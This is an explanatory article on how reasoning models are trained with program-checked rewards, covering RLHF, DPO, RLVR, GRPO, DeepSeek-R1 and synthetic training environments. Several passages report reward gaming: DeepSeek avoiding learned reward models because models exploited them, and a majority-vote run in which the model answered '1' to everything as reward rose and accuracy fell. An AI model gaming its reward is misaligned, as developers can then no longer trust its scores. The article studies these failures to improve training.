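# Reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards: what human input remains and where it is shrinking

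## How does training on checkable answers differ from training on human preferences?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, sometimes at great length, before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Both companies trained their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one.

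Earlier chat models got their reward from human opinion. People compared answers, and training moved the model towards the sort they picked. Reasoning models get much of their reward from a program that checks whether the final answer is right, without a person having to look at it. People still do a good deal of work before such a program can run.

### Pretraining and example answers

In pretraining, the first stage, developers use a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that make it up) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but isn't necessarily useful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web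 page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. A base model given a question may well continue with four more questions, since many web pages contain lists of questions.

OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a further-trained version of GPT-3. The model is very old by the field's standards, but it is still a useful historical example because its developers counted the human labour that went into it.

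OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and first had them write example answers. Training a model to imitate such answers is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Of the 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set, contractors wrote 11,295 and customers supplied 1,430. The 11,295 figure somewhat overstates how much the contractors wrote, because the researchers made several training items from one instruction by pairing it with different sets of examples.

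Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is limited by the need for someone who can write a good answer. Picking the better of two answers is less demanding, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Records of these judgments are called preference data.

### Rewards from people's preferences

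Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns preference data into a reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games before it was used for language. People spent roughly five hours providing 5,000 labels, or under four seconds a label, which is less time than it takes to judge a written answer.

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 training prompts. Four ranked answers give six pairs and nine give 36, so the rankings produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, ties aside. But reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers, and people can't rank them all as they appear. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer.

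A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To fit it, one needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, borrowed from statistics:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted probability that people choose one answer over another is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people would choose A 73% of the time. The penalty in training is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. If the contractor chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the contractor chose B, it is 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. Repeating this over all the comparisons produces scores that match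 people's choices as closely as the network allows.

That formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero and no meaning outside the comparison. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

The last stage needs prompts but no new labels. InstructGPT answered prompts from a set of 31,144 that customers had submitted, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted InstructGPT to score higher. The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the score when InstructGPT's output probabilities moved away from those of the SFT model, as measured by the KL divergence. The penalty matters because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the reward model is accurate only on answers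 that resemble the ones people compared. A model that moves too far from the SFT model can get high scores for answers nobody would like.

Training on human preferences worked for InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the preference data was noisy. Contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, about as well as one contractor predicts another, so there may have been little more to learn from the data. The reward model also partly reflected company policy, because the contractors were following OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, then reversed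 the order for the final evaluation.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets rid of the separate reward model and of the reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward, one can write down the model that would be best under the reward-minus-penalty objective, and then turn the equation round, so that the reward appears in terms of the model:

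score = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here β sets the strength of the drift penalty, and the reference model is usually the SFT model. The last term is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer, but it cancels because the preference formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore train the model directly on the comparisons. For example, if β is 0.1 and the model has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the difference is 0.14. The formula converts this to a 53% preference, and training continues to increase the difference. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, and developers use it widely, but it needs the comparisons just as much.

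### Rewards from a program

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly published training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced the reward model in the RLHF objective with a verification function. The paper named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned 0, minus the same kind of drift penalty used in RLHF.

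The training set had 29,946 prompts. Half were mathematics problems from two existing collections, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder, competition-style problems). For these, a program extracted the model's final answer and compared it with the answer key. The other half were instructions with a constraint that software can check, such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs".

*Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, uses examples to contrast preference scoring with checkable answers. When a model explains opportunity cost, a scorer has to weigh the explanation's clarity, accuracy and completeness, with no definitive answer to compare it against. When the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, a one-line script can find the model's boxed answer and check whether it is 77. For a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the verifier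 runs the code on a few inputs and gives a reward of 1 if every output is right. Some set-ups give partial credit for passing some of the tests.

The Fibonacci case also explains the name. Lambert recalls that the team first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. But many different programs can pass a test for computing Fibonacci numbers, and many different answers can pass a test for having three paragraphs, so neither task has a single true answer. "Verifiable" fits these tasks too. The idea predates the name, since several groups had rewarded language models for correct mathematics or working code before 2024. Lambert and colleagues credit those groups. Their own contribution was to broaden the set of checkable tasks and make the method part of training a general-purpose assistant.

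A verifier of this sort checks only the boxed number, not the working above it, so the reward doesn't require the trace to be sound, tidy, or in one language. In RLHF, a person could at least in principle rate a muddled explanation lower.

An answer key stays valid longer than a set of preferences. As a model trained by RLHF changes, its answers become less like the ones people ranked, and Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons of the newest model's answers and training a new reward model on them. The sum of the primes below 20 is 77 however the model changes. A developer can therefore reuse the same problems many times. Some of the *Tülu 3* experiments made about 13 passes through GSM8K, and Lambert reports that other work made hundreds or thousands of passes over a handful of problems. But a key that stays correct does not make training safe to run forever, because it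 covers only some of the model's skills. When Lambert and colleagues loosened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model drifted further and its average score across all their tests usually fell.

### How a reward becomes an update

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model gets 1 on that problem anyway. PPO therefore trains another network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward. The value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it requires a lot of extra memory and compute. It can also introduce human preferences into training on checkable answers. Lambert and colleagues used PPO for their RLVR stage and got the best results when they started the value model from a reward model trained on preference data.

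DeepSeek removed the value model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a model gives four answers to one problem and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for the right answer and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. The update then makes every token of the right answer more probable and every token of the wrong answers less probable, within a limit on how far one step may go.

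Every token gets the same 1.73, so if the model makes mistakes in its working and then guesses the right answer, the mistakes are rewarded as much as the guess. The hope is that, over many problems, sound steps appear in right answers more often than unsound ones and so are reinforced on balance.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. *DeepSeek-R1* uses groups of 16 answers. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87. If 15 are right, each has an advantage of 0.26, and the one wrong answer has an advantage of −3.87.

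GRPO and RLVR are separate choices, though they are often used together. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with scores from a learned reward model, and *Tülu 3* used verifiable rewards without GRPO.

If all four answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation in the denominator are both 0. The formula is then undefined, and standard implementations set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. Some versions, including the one in *QuasiMoTTo* (2026), don't divide by the standard deviation and get 0 directly. Four wrong answers give the same result, and in either case the model learns nothing from the problem on that step.

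In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained a small mathematics model only on 190 problems it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantage vanished, and the drift penalty, which only keeps a model near its starting point, dominated the updates.

So the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for the particular model. How narrow is the usable band? *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure, for a model that solves the problem with probability p:

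expected attempts = 1 / (p × (1 − p)) − 1

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it needs three attempts on average to produce both a correct and an incorrect answer. If the chance is 1%, it needs about 100, and a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including both.

The range of useful problems also shifts as a model improves, because the model comes to always solve problems that it used to solve only on some attempts. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, shows the number of always-solved problems rising during a run. It discards every group of attempts whose rewards are all the same and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this favours problems of medium difficulty and abandons the hard ones, where a model has most to gain, and proposes spending extra attempts on those instead.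 *LEEPS* (2026) tries to pick useful problems before the model attempts them.

More mixed groups may not be enough, though. In the experiments of *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), with eight attempts per problem, the problems labelled unlearnable still gave a usable group on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable problems and 5.26 for easy ones. A simple shortage of usable groups therefore does not explain the failure to learn these problems.

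Even with a set of problems that have correct answers, a person or program still has to match the problems to the model and keep doing so as the model changes.

### What o1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed

*Tülu 3* used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a final step after preference training, with answers capped at 2,048 tokens. This step raised the smallest model's score from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. These gains were useful but too small to suggest that RLVR would lead to a new class of model.

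Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had announced o1 and described a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would have placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the mathematics olympiad. People had been getting chains of thought for years by adding "think step by step" to a prompt, and Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of o1 as a specialized extension of that trick. Reinforcement learning differs from prompting because it can strengthen any habit that ends in a reward, while a prompt draws out habits the model already has from text people wrote.

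*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) published a detailed training recipe and downloadable model weights. For reasoning problems, rules gave one reward for a correct answer and another for placing the trace and the answer inside the right markers. DeepSeek deliberately avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had seen models find ways to exploit them in large-scale training. It allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, 16 times the *Tülu 3* cap, and in one run, R1-Zero, it used no example answers.

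Lambert describes the change as mostly a reallocation, with far more RLVR and the other stages reordered around it. Training for the final R1 still used reward models for general requests, and reasoning models still go through large amounts of RLHF.

### Where a person can enter

People can therefore contribute at many points besides the reward. In the table below, a rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer, and an audit is a person's inspection of a model, its traces or its verifier. Another model can do some of this work instead of a person. For R1's helpfulness training, DeepSeek used its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge the 66,000 preference pairs.

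| Entry point | What a person supplies | Where it goes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Writing, mostly done for other purposes | The base model | The web text behind GPT-3 |
| Example answers | Good answers to imitate | SFT | Contractors' answers for 12,725 prompts (Ouyang and colleagues) |
| Example traces | Worked reasoning to imitate | A small round of SFT before reinforcement learning, called a cold start | Thousands of traces in a conversational style (*DeepSeek-R1*) |
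| Problems | Questions and tasks at a suitable difficulty | RLHF and RLVR | 31,144 customer prompts (Ouyang and colleagues); GSM8K and MATH (Lambert and colleagues) |
| Answer keys and tests | The right result, or code that recognises one | The verifier in RLVR | Keys to 14,973 mathematics problems (Lambert and colleagues) |
| Preferences | A choice between answers, or a ranking | A reward model, or DPO | Rankings for 33,207 prompts (Ouyang and colleagues) |
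| Rubrics | Written criteria for a human or machine judge | Grades and labels that become rewards | Safety guidelines behind the "safe" and "unsafe" labels on answers to 106,000 prompts (*DeepSeek-R1*) |
| Audits | Inspection of outputs, traces or the verifier | Decisions to correct, retrain or release | Labelers' ratings of InstructGPT on prompts from customers outside the training data (Ouyang and colleagues) |

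## What do people still supply when a program gives the reward?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known model that learned long reasoning without copying human-written traces. DeepSeek trained it alongside R1, directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without example answers or preference data. Training recipes that include those stages will generally also need whatever human input R1-Zero still needed.

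### The R1-Zero run

At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program scored all 512 answers, GRPO turned the scores into advantages, and the model's parameters were updated once. The rewards for a correct answer and for correct use of the markers counted equally.

The only guidance was a template of a few sentences that DeepSeek wrapped around every question. It described a conversation in which an assistant first thinks about the problem and then answers, and it named the markers to use. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team left out advice about how to think because it wanted to see what the model would develop without it.

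DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps. On AIME 2024, a math contest for US high-school students in which every answer is a number, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common only after about step 8,000.

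Nobody wrote examples of these habits for this run, and DeepSeek describes them as having emerged by themselves. But at step 8,200 the team doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that accuracy and response length both jumped at that point. Some of the late change may therefore have come from a person changing a setting.

DeepSeek left human traces out of R1-Zero's training because they are slow and expensive to collect at scale, and because it suspected they would hold the model back. People who write out a solution often omit the moments when they check a step or correct a mistake, so a model that imitates them doesn't learn to do either. It may also never try a method that people wouldn't use. The R1-Zero run does not test this hypothesis directly, because that would take a second model that differed only in having seen human traces. The final R1 started from thousands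 of traces in a conversational, human style and reached 79.8% on AIME 2024. That is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since R1 also had other kinds of training and many of those traces began as R1-Zero's output.

DeepSeek ruled out learned reward models for reasoning tasks, both those that score individual steps and those that score the final answer. The company cites the risk that the model being trained would exploit the reward model, the resources needed to retrain the reward model repeatedly, and the added complexity of the pipeline.

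A program graded about 5.3 million answers during R1-Zero's training (10,400 steps with 512 answers each). A person who spent one minute on each would need roughly 89,000 hours, or 44 years of full-time work. RLHF doesn't have people grade every answer either, but it does need new human comparisons as the model changes, and R1-Zero needed none.

With RLVR, people no longer have to grade each answer. They still have to supply an answer key or a set of tests for each problem before training can use it. They also have to decide which subjects to train on and what a program should accept as correct in each.

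### The questions behind the run

DeepSeek's reasoning questions, all in Chinese or English, covered four domains.

| Domain | Prompts | What the questions were | What the program checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition problems, from regional contests to international olympiads | Whether the final number, expression or equation matched a reference answer |
| Coding | 17,000 | Algorithm competition problems, and bugs from real GitHub projects | Whether the code passed a set of tests |
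| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, nearly half of them in chemistry | Whether the model chose the right option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Brain teasers and puzzles from the web, plus puzzles that software generated | Whether the option or number was right |

These figures are not fully consistent. The coding row follows the table in *DeepSeek-R1*, but the accompanying text lists 17,000 competition problems and another 8,000 bug fixes. It is also unclear how many different questions R1-Zero saw. DeepSeek reports that the 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 passes through the data. At 32 questions a step, that would imply about 208,000 different questions, far more than the four domains contain.

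Teachers and contest organisers did most of the work in the mathematics row before DeepSeek became involved, writing problems and working out the answers, usually for students. DeepSeek's staff then had to find this material and make it usable. The paper's list of contributions credits two people with work on the strategy for selecting the reinforcement learning data, and two with leading data labelling across the whole project. The team took its mathematics questions only from competitions held before 2023 and filtered out those that overlapped with the test questions, so that the model would not score well on AIME 2024 just because it had trained on its problems.

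The team also chose and formatted its questions so that a program could check the answers. It converted the logic puzzles from the web to multiple choice so that grading would be consistent. With four options, though, a model that guesses will earn the reward a quarter of the time.

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct, so the mathematics reward came only from problems that end in a short answer. If a question asks for the value of x, a program can compare the answer with a key, after some algebra to recognise equivalent expressions. A question that asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes already states the conclusion, so a verifier would have to judge every step of the argument. Comparing it with a reference proof wouldn't work, because two valid proofs may have hardly a sentence in common.

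DeepSeek concludes that the key to reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. That seems a fair description of the training run, but people had written most of the questions and reference answers, as well as the pretraining text from which the base model had already learned a good deal of mathematics and code.

### Tests from old competition entries

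Mathematics problems often come with an answer, but programming problems need tests, and good tests are harder to find. While preparing the cold-start data for R1, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming contest websites that run submitted programs on hidden inputs. The sites' original tests weren't publicly available, so DeepSeek had no way to check solutions.

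An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote short Python programs that generate the test inputs. Its prompt included a worked example about counting certain substrings, with generators for very long random strings, strings of one repeated letter, and strings of two alternating letters. Such inputs can make an inefficient program exceed its time limit even if its logic is correct.

A model's tests may themselves be wrong, and DeepSeek used old contest submissions to filter them in two steps:

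1. It ran submissions already known to be correct. If these gave wrong outputs on a test, the test was invalid and DeepSeek removed it. A generated string longer than the problem permits could cause this, for example.
2. It ran submissions already known to be incorrect, and chose sets of tests that exposed their faults. If a set of tests lets a known bad program through, it will let a model's bad program through too.

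The contestants had written those programs to win contests, and DeepSeek reused them. Even the failed entries were useful, because plausible wrong answers help show whether a test is strict enough. But this method selects tests that catch the mistakes people made, and a model may make different ones.

### Environments from existing software

A competition problem fits into a prompt, but much of the training in 2025 and 2026 was for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company database. To train an agent, a developer needs an environment, a task to set in it and a grader to decide whether the agent succeeded. The environment is an isolated computer with the right files and software, reset to the same starting state for every attempt. R1 had little training of this kind because, according to DeepSeek, each software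 task takes a long time to evaluate.

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had built more than 85,000 tasks for agents. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 24,667 coding tasks, 50,275 web search tasks, 5,908 tasks that use a code notebook, and 4,417 general tasks such as planning a trip. The first three groups used real tools, while models built both the environments and the questions for the general tasks.

The coding tasks came from GitHub, where many programmers keep their projects. Users report problems there as "issues", and programmers propose fixes as "pull requests". If a fix comes with tests, the project already contains a task (the issue), a solution (the fix) and a grader (the tests). DeepSeek went through millions of pairs of issues and pull requests and kept those with a reasonable description, a fix and tests.

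The old software still has to run, which can mean finding the right versions of other programs it depended on. DeepSeek gave this job to an agent powered by its own model. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the programmer's fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the tests that had passed before. People had written both the fix used to check the environment and the tests used as the grader.

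*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes a similar pipeline that produced more than 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. *ProgramGym* (2026) starts from 30,459 repositories, which are candidates rather than working environments, and has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write and repair the scripts that build each program.

Agents do not always succeed at building working environments. *EnvAgent* (2026) tested a group of cooperating agents on 54 repositories and research projects. The group built 43.5 working environments on average across four model settings, compared with 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code. The paper still calls building environments a bottleneck.

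A repository with one good set of tests can yield many tasks. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team made about 800,000 coding tasks, largely by adding bugs to working software. The team used models and fixed rules to add the bugs, and kept a bug only if the existing tests failed with it and passed once the team reversed the change. The pipeline then generated a bug report like one a user might write, and hid the tests that would have revealed the bug.

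Here the amount of human work depends more on the number of repositories than on the number of problems. Programmers wrote each repository's code and tests once, and a model can plant many bugs in that code. The 800,000 tasks therefore probably vary less than 800,000 real bug reports would.

Models can also write the tests. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, a system in which one agent builds the environment, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi describes agents that pick out a function in an existing program, observe what it does, and turn that behaviour into a specification with an environment to run it in. This method still needs a program that somebody wrote, but it doesn't need an issue or pull request.

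### Environments that models invent

Office work has fewer ready-made graders. For its general tasks, DeepSeek gave an agent a category such as travel planning and had it gather data from the web into a database. The agent then wrote tools for querying the database, a simple task, a program to solve the task, and another program to check the solution. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised one of the two programs. Once the solution passed, the agent made the task harder and repeated the process.

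One resulting task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The price of the second night's hotel determines that day's meal budget and the minimum restaurant ratings. Finding a plan that meets these constraints takes a long search, but a few lines of code can check a finished one.

The same agent wrote the task, the solution and the checker, so their agreement shows that they are consistent with each other, but not that a traveller would care about the task. DeepSeek removed every task that its model failed in all 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. This filter should catch broken, impossible tasks, though it will also remove some that are sound but too hard.

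Later projects simulate whole workplaces. *AgentMercury* (2026) has 43,300 tasks in 4,326 imaginary companies from 2,287 industries. Xiaomi built thousands of environments for general professional work, with local imitations of business software that reproduce the original's operations and error messages. One agent plans the files and databases, several others fill them in parallel, and a reviewing agent checks that names, dates and sums agree across documents. The grader uses code to check facts, such as a value in a database, and a language model to assess parts that need judgment.

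Models now do some of the checking of graders, too. For each coding task in *MiMo-V2.6*, one agent makes four attempts, and an auditing agent independently judges which are correct. The tests may be too loose if they pass a solution the auditor considers wrong, or too strict if they fail one it considers right, so either kind of disagreement marks the task for further review. Where a reference fix exists, Xiaomi also runs the tests on it eight times to check that the result is always the same.

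Developers also use models to choose problems of the right difficulty. For mathematics and science, Z.ai kept questions that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve.

DeepSeek trains its model to write better tasks. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the reward for writing a task depends on whether the task is hard enough and whether its problem, environment and grader are free of serious flaws. The company writes that constructing tasks used to take substantial manual effort and that its model can now do some of it, though the ability "remains far from perfect". It also attributes essentially all of its gains from this round of post-training to better data and environments, because it did not change the training algorithms. This is a developer's judgment of its own work, but it suggests that much now depends on the supply of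 tasks.

### What each new domain needs

If models can write tasks, environments and graders, people mostly need to show them what real work looks like. DeepSeek built the agent tasks for *DeepSeek-V3.2* from web and model-generated material, using no questions from user interactions. Nine months later, it was asking employees and outside partners to use its newest model in their daily work and, if willing, to send back sessions and complaints. Its agents copied the interfaces that appeared in those sessions and built environments that recreated the reported failures. Xiaomi likewise collected coding requests from its employees and licensed more data from vendors.

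This material is still human feedback, although the people who supply it aren't grading answers for a reward model. It determines which weaknesses the training addresses, and one complaint can lead to an environment that the model attempts many times.

Training tasks in specialist fields still depend on experts. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which presents a model for engineering, describes a pipeline that turned real work scenarios reviewed by experts into environments and multi-step tasks. These were for training agents for the semiconductor industry, where suitable data is scarce. Z.ai worked with annotation companies on mathematics and science questions, including some meant to be answered with external tools. For command-line tasks, it started from a collection of real examples, had a model invent variations, and had an agent correct the results against criteria that people had written. This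 produced thousands of environments from a much smaller amount of human writing.

People also have to decide what counts as success, and a decision made once for a domain can apply to every task in it. For example, in Xiaomi's cybersecurity training, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. The problems come from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software for crashes and has tens of thousands of flaws that people have confirmed by hand.

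Rewarding any crash would work poorly, because a large program may crash in dozens of ways unrelated to the flaw in question. The CyberGym benchmark instead accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. Xiaomi found this unreliable too, since a repair may be incomplete or the two versions may differ in other ways. A language model used as a judge gave different verdicts on the same input.

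Xiaomi's team took two facts from the original crash report, the type of error and where it occurred in the project's code, and required a match on both. A program can check this instantly and gets the same result every time. The engineers had to understand how software crashes to write this rule, but they could then apply it to the whole collection without looking at any answers.

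## How little human data can reasoning training run on?

Most pipelines that developers use start with something people wrote, such as an exam problem, a contest entry or a bug fix. During 2025, several research groups removed this material piece by piece to see when training would stop working. They cut thousands of problems down to one, discarded the answer key, had the model write its own problems, and even assigned rewards at random. Scores rose in every case, at least for a while and on at least one family of models.

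That family is Alibaba's Qwen2.5, especially its mathematics version, Qwen2.5-Math. Nearly all of these experiments used it, which matters a great deal.

### One training problem

In the problem, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds on a sail of 2 square feet, and the task is to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7 miles per hour. The answer key gives 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

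In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on only this problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of it and sampled eight answers to each copy, so the model attempted it 1,024 times per step. Its score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on all 1,209 problems in the collection that the sail problem came from gave 75.2%. Training on a single geometry problem worked about as well on MATH-500 and raised the average score across six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the full collection.

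"One example" somewhat understates the data used, because the researchers first trained the model on all 1,209 problems to find promising ones, ranking them by how much its success rate on each varied during the run. The ranking doesn't seem to have been essential, though. Training on a single problem added at least 28 points on MATH-500 for all but two of the other problems they tried. The model almost never earned a reward on those two, because one had a wrong answer in the key and the other was too hard.

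The sail problem can't have taught the model much mathematics, because the model could already solve it. Before any training, 57.8% of its attempts ended in 12.7 or 12.70, and another 6.3% ended in 12.8, the answer in the key. Some of the improvement came from format. An untrained base model may ramble and never state a final answer (one of its published attempts repeats the word "Highlight" until it stops), and the grader counts that as a failure even if the model can solve the problem. Training on almost any problem teaches it to state a final answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to this change in format, including in the run on the full collection, although they find that the sail problem added something beyond it.

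The model was solving the sail problem almost every time before step 100, yet its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. This is odd because GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is right. The likely explanation is an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the model for keeping its choice of next token varied. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after about step 150. The variety presumably kept producing occasional wrong answers for GRPO to compare with the right ones. By step 1,860 the model's attempts at the sail problem had turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to the test problems were still readable and mostly right.

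The researchers then removed the reward altogether and kept only the entropy bonus. MATH-500 still rose to 63.4%, a gain of 27.4 points with no information about any answer. They also tried changing the answer key:

| Answer that earned the reward | MATH-500 after training |
|---|---|
| 12.7 (correct to one decimal place) | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0% |
| 929725 (wrong, and the model practically never gives it) | 64.4% |

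Rewarding the believable wrong answer, 4, did more harm than rewarding the absurd one, 929725, because a model that sometimes outputs 4 can learn to repeat the mistake. If the model never outputs 929725, it never gets the reward, so only the entropy bonus and the drift penalty affect it.

The effect was smaller outside the Qwen family. Training on the sail problem raised the average score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, from 17.5% to 19.0%, while training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 19.8%. One example nearly matched the full collection because neither helped much. A later paper, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem designed to combine several subjects works better than any natural one.

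### A majority vote in place of the answer key

Training on a single problem still requires its answer, but *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on problems without their answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and a program uses the most common final answer as the key. Attempts that match the key receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. The program uses 32 of the 64 attempts to update the model, and it recomputes the key from new attempts the next time the question comes up.

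TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, where the model's progress closely followed that of a model trained on the same questions with the true answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on one mathematics test also raised scores on the others, so the model was doing more than settling on answers to particular questions.

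Voting can produce mostly correct rewards even when the majority answer is wrong. On AIME, the voted answer was correct for only 37% of the questions at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those a true answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues use the term "lucky hit" for a correct reward that comes from a wrong key. Suppose the right answer is 5, and ten attempts produce 8 three times, 5 once, and six different wrong answers. The vote picks 8. The three 8s wrongly earn a reward and the 5 wrongly earns none, but the other six attempts earn 0, as they should, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

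The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because if about 13% of a model's attempts are right, a broken verifier that gave every attempt 0 would be correct about 87% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it. In the example with ten attempts, the four mistaken rewards determine the direction of the update, and GRPO would make 8 more likely and 5 less likely. For training to help, the model has to gain more from the questions where the vote is right than it loses on the rest. That seems to have happened here, since the model's votes improved along with its individual answers. In one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average attempt after training scored more than 20 points higher than the original majority vote.

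Majority voting depends heavily on the model's prior knowledge. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained on each level separately. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. Majority voting carried over to other model families better than training on the single example had. Llama-3.1-8B's average over four tests rose from 26.8% to 35.0%, though a Mistral model fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME.

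The loop can fail with longer training. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote, and the model drifted towards answering "1" to every question. Once most attempts at a question answered 1, that became the majority answer, and every attempt that matched it was rewarded. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. The paper's remedy keeps the update from acting directly on the tokens of the final answer, so that it reinforces only the working.

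*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on true answers, on majority votes, and on majority votes with the wrong ones removed, and it identifies the wrong votes as the cause of collapse. Training on all the majority votes improved the model at first and then ruined it, with the votes growing steadily less accurate before the collapse. Removing the wrong votes kept training stable, but identifying them requires an answer key.

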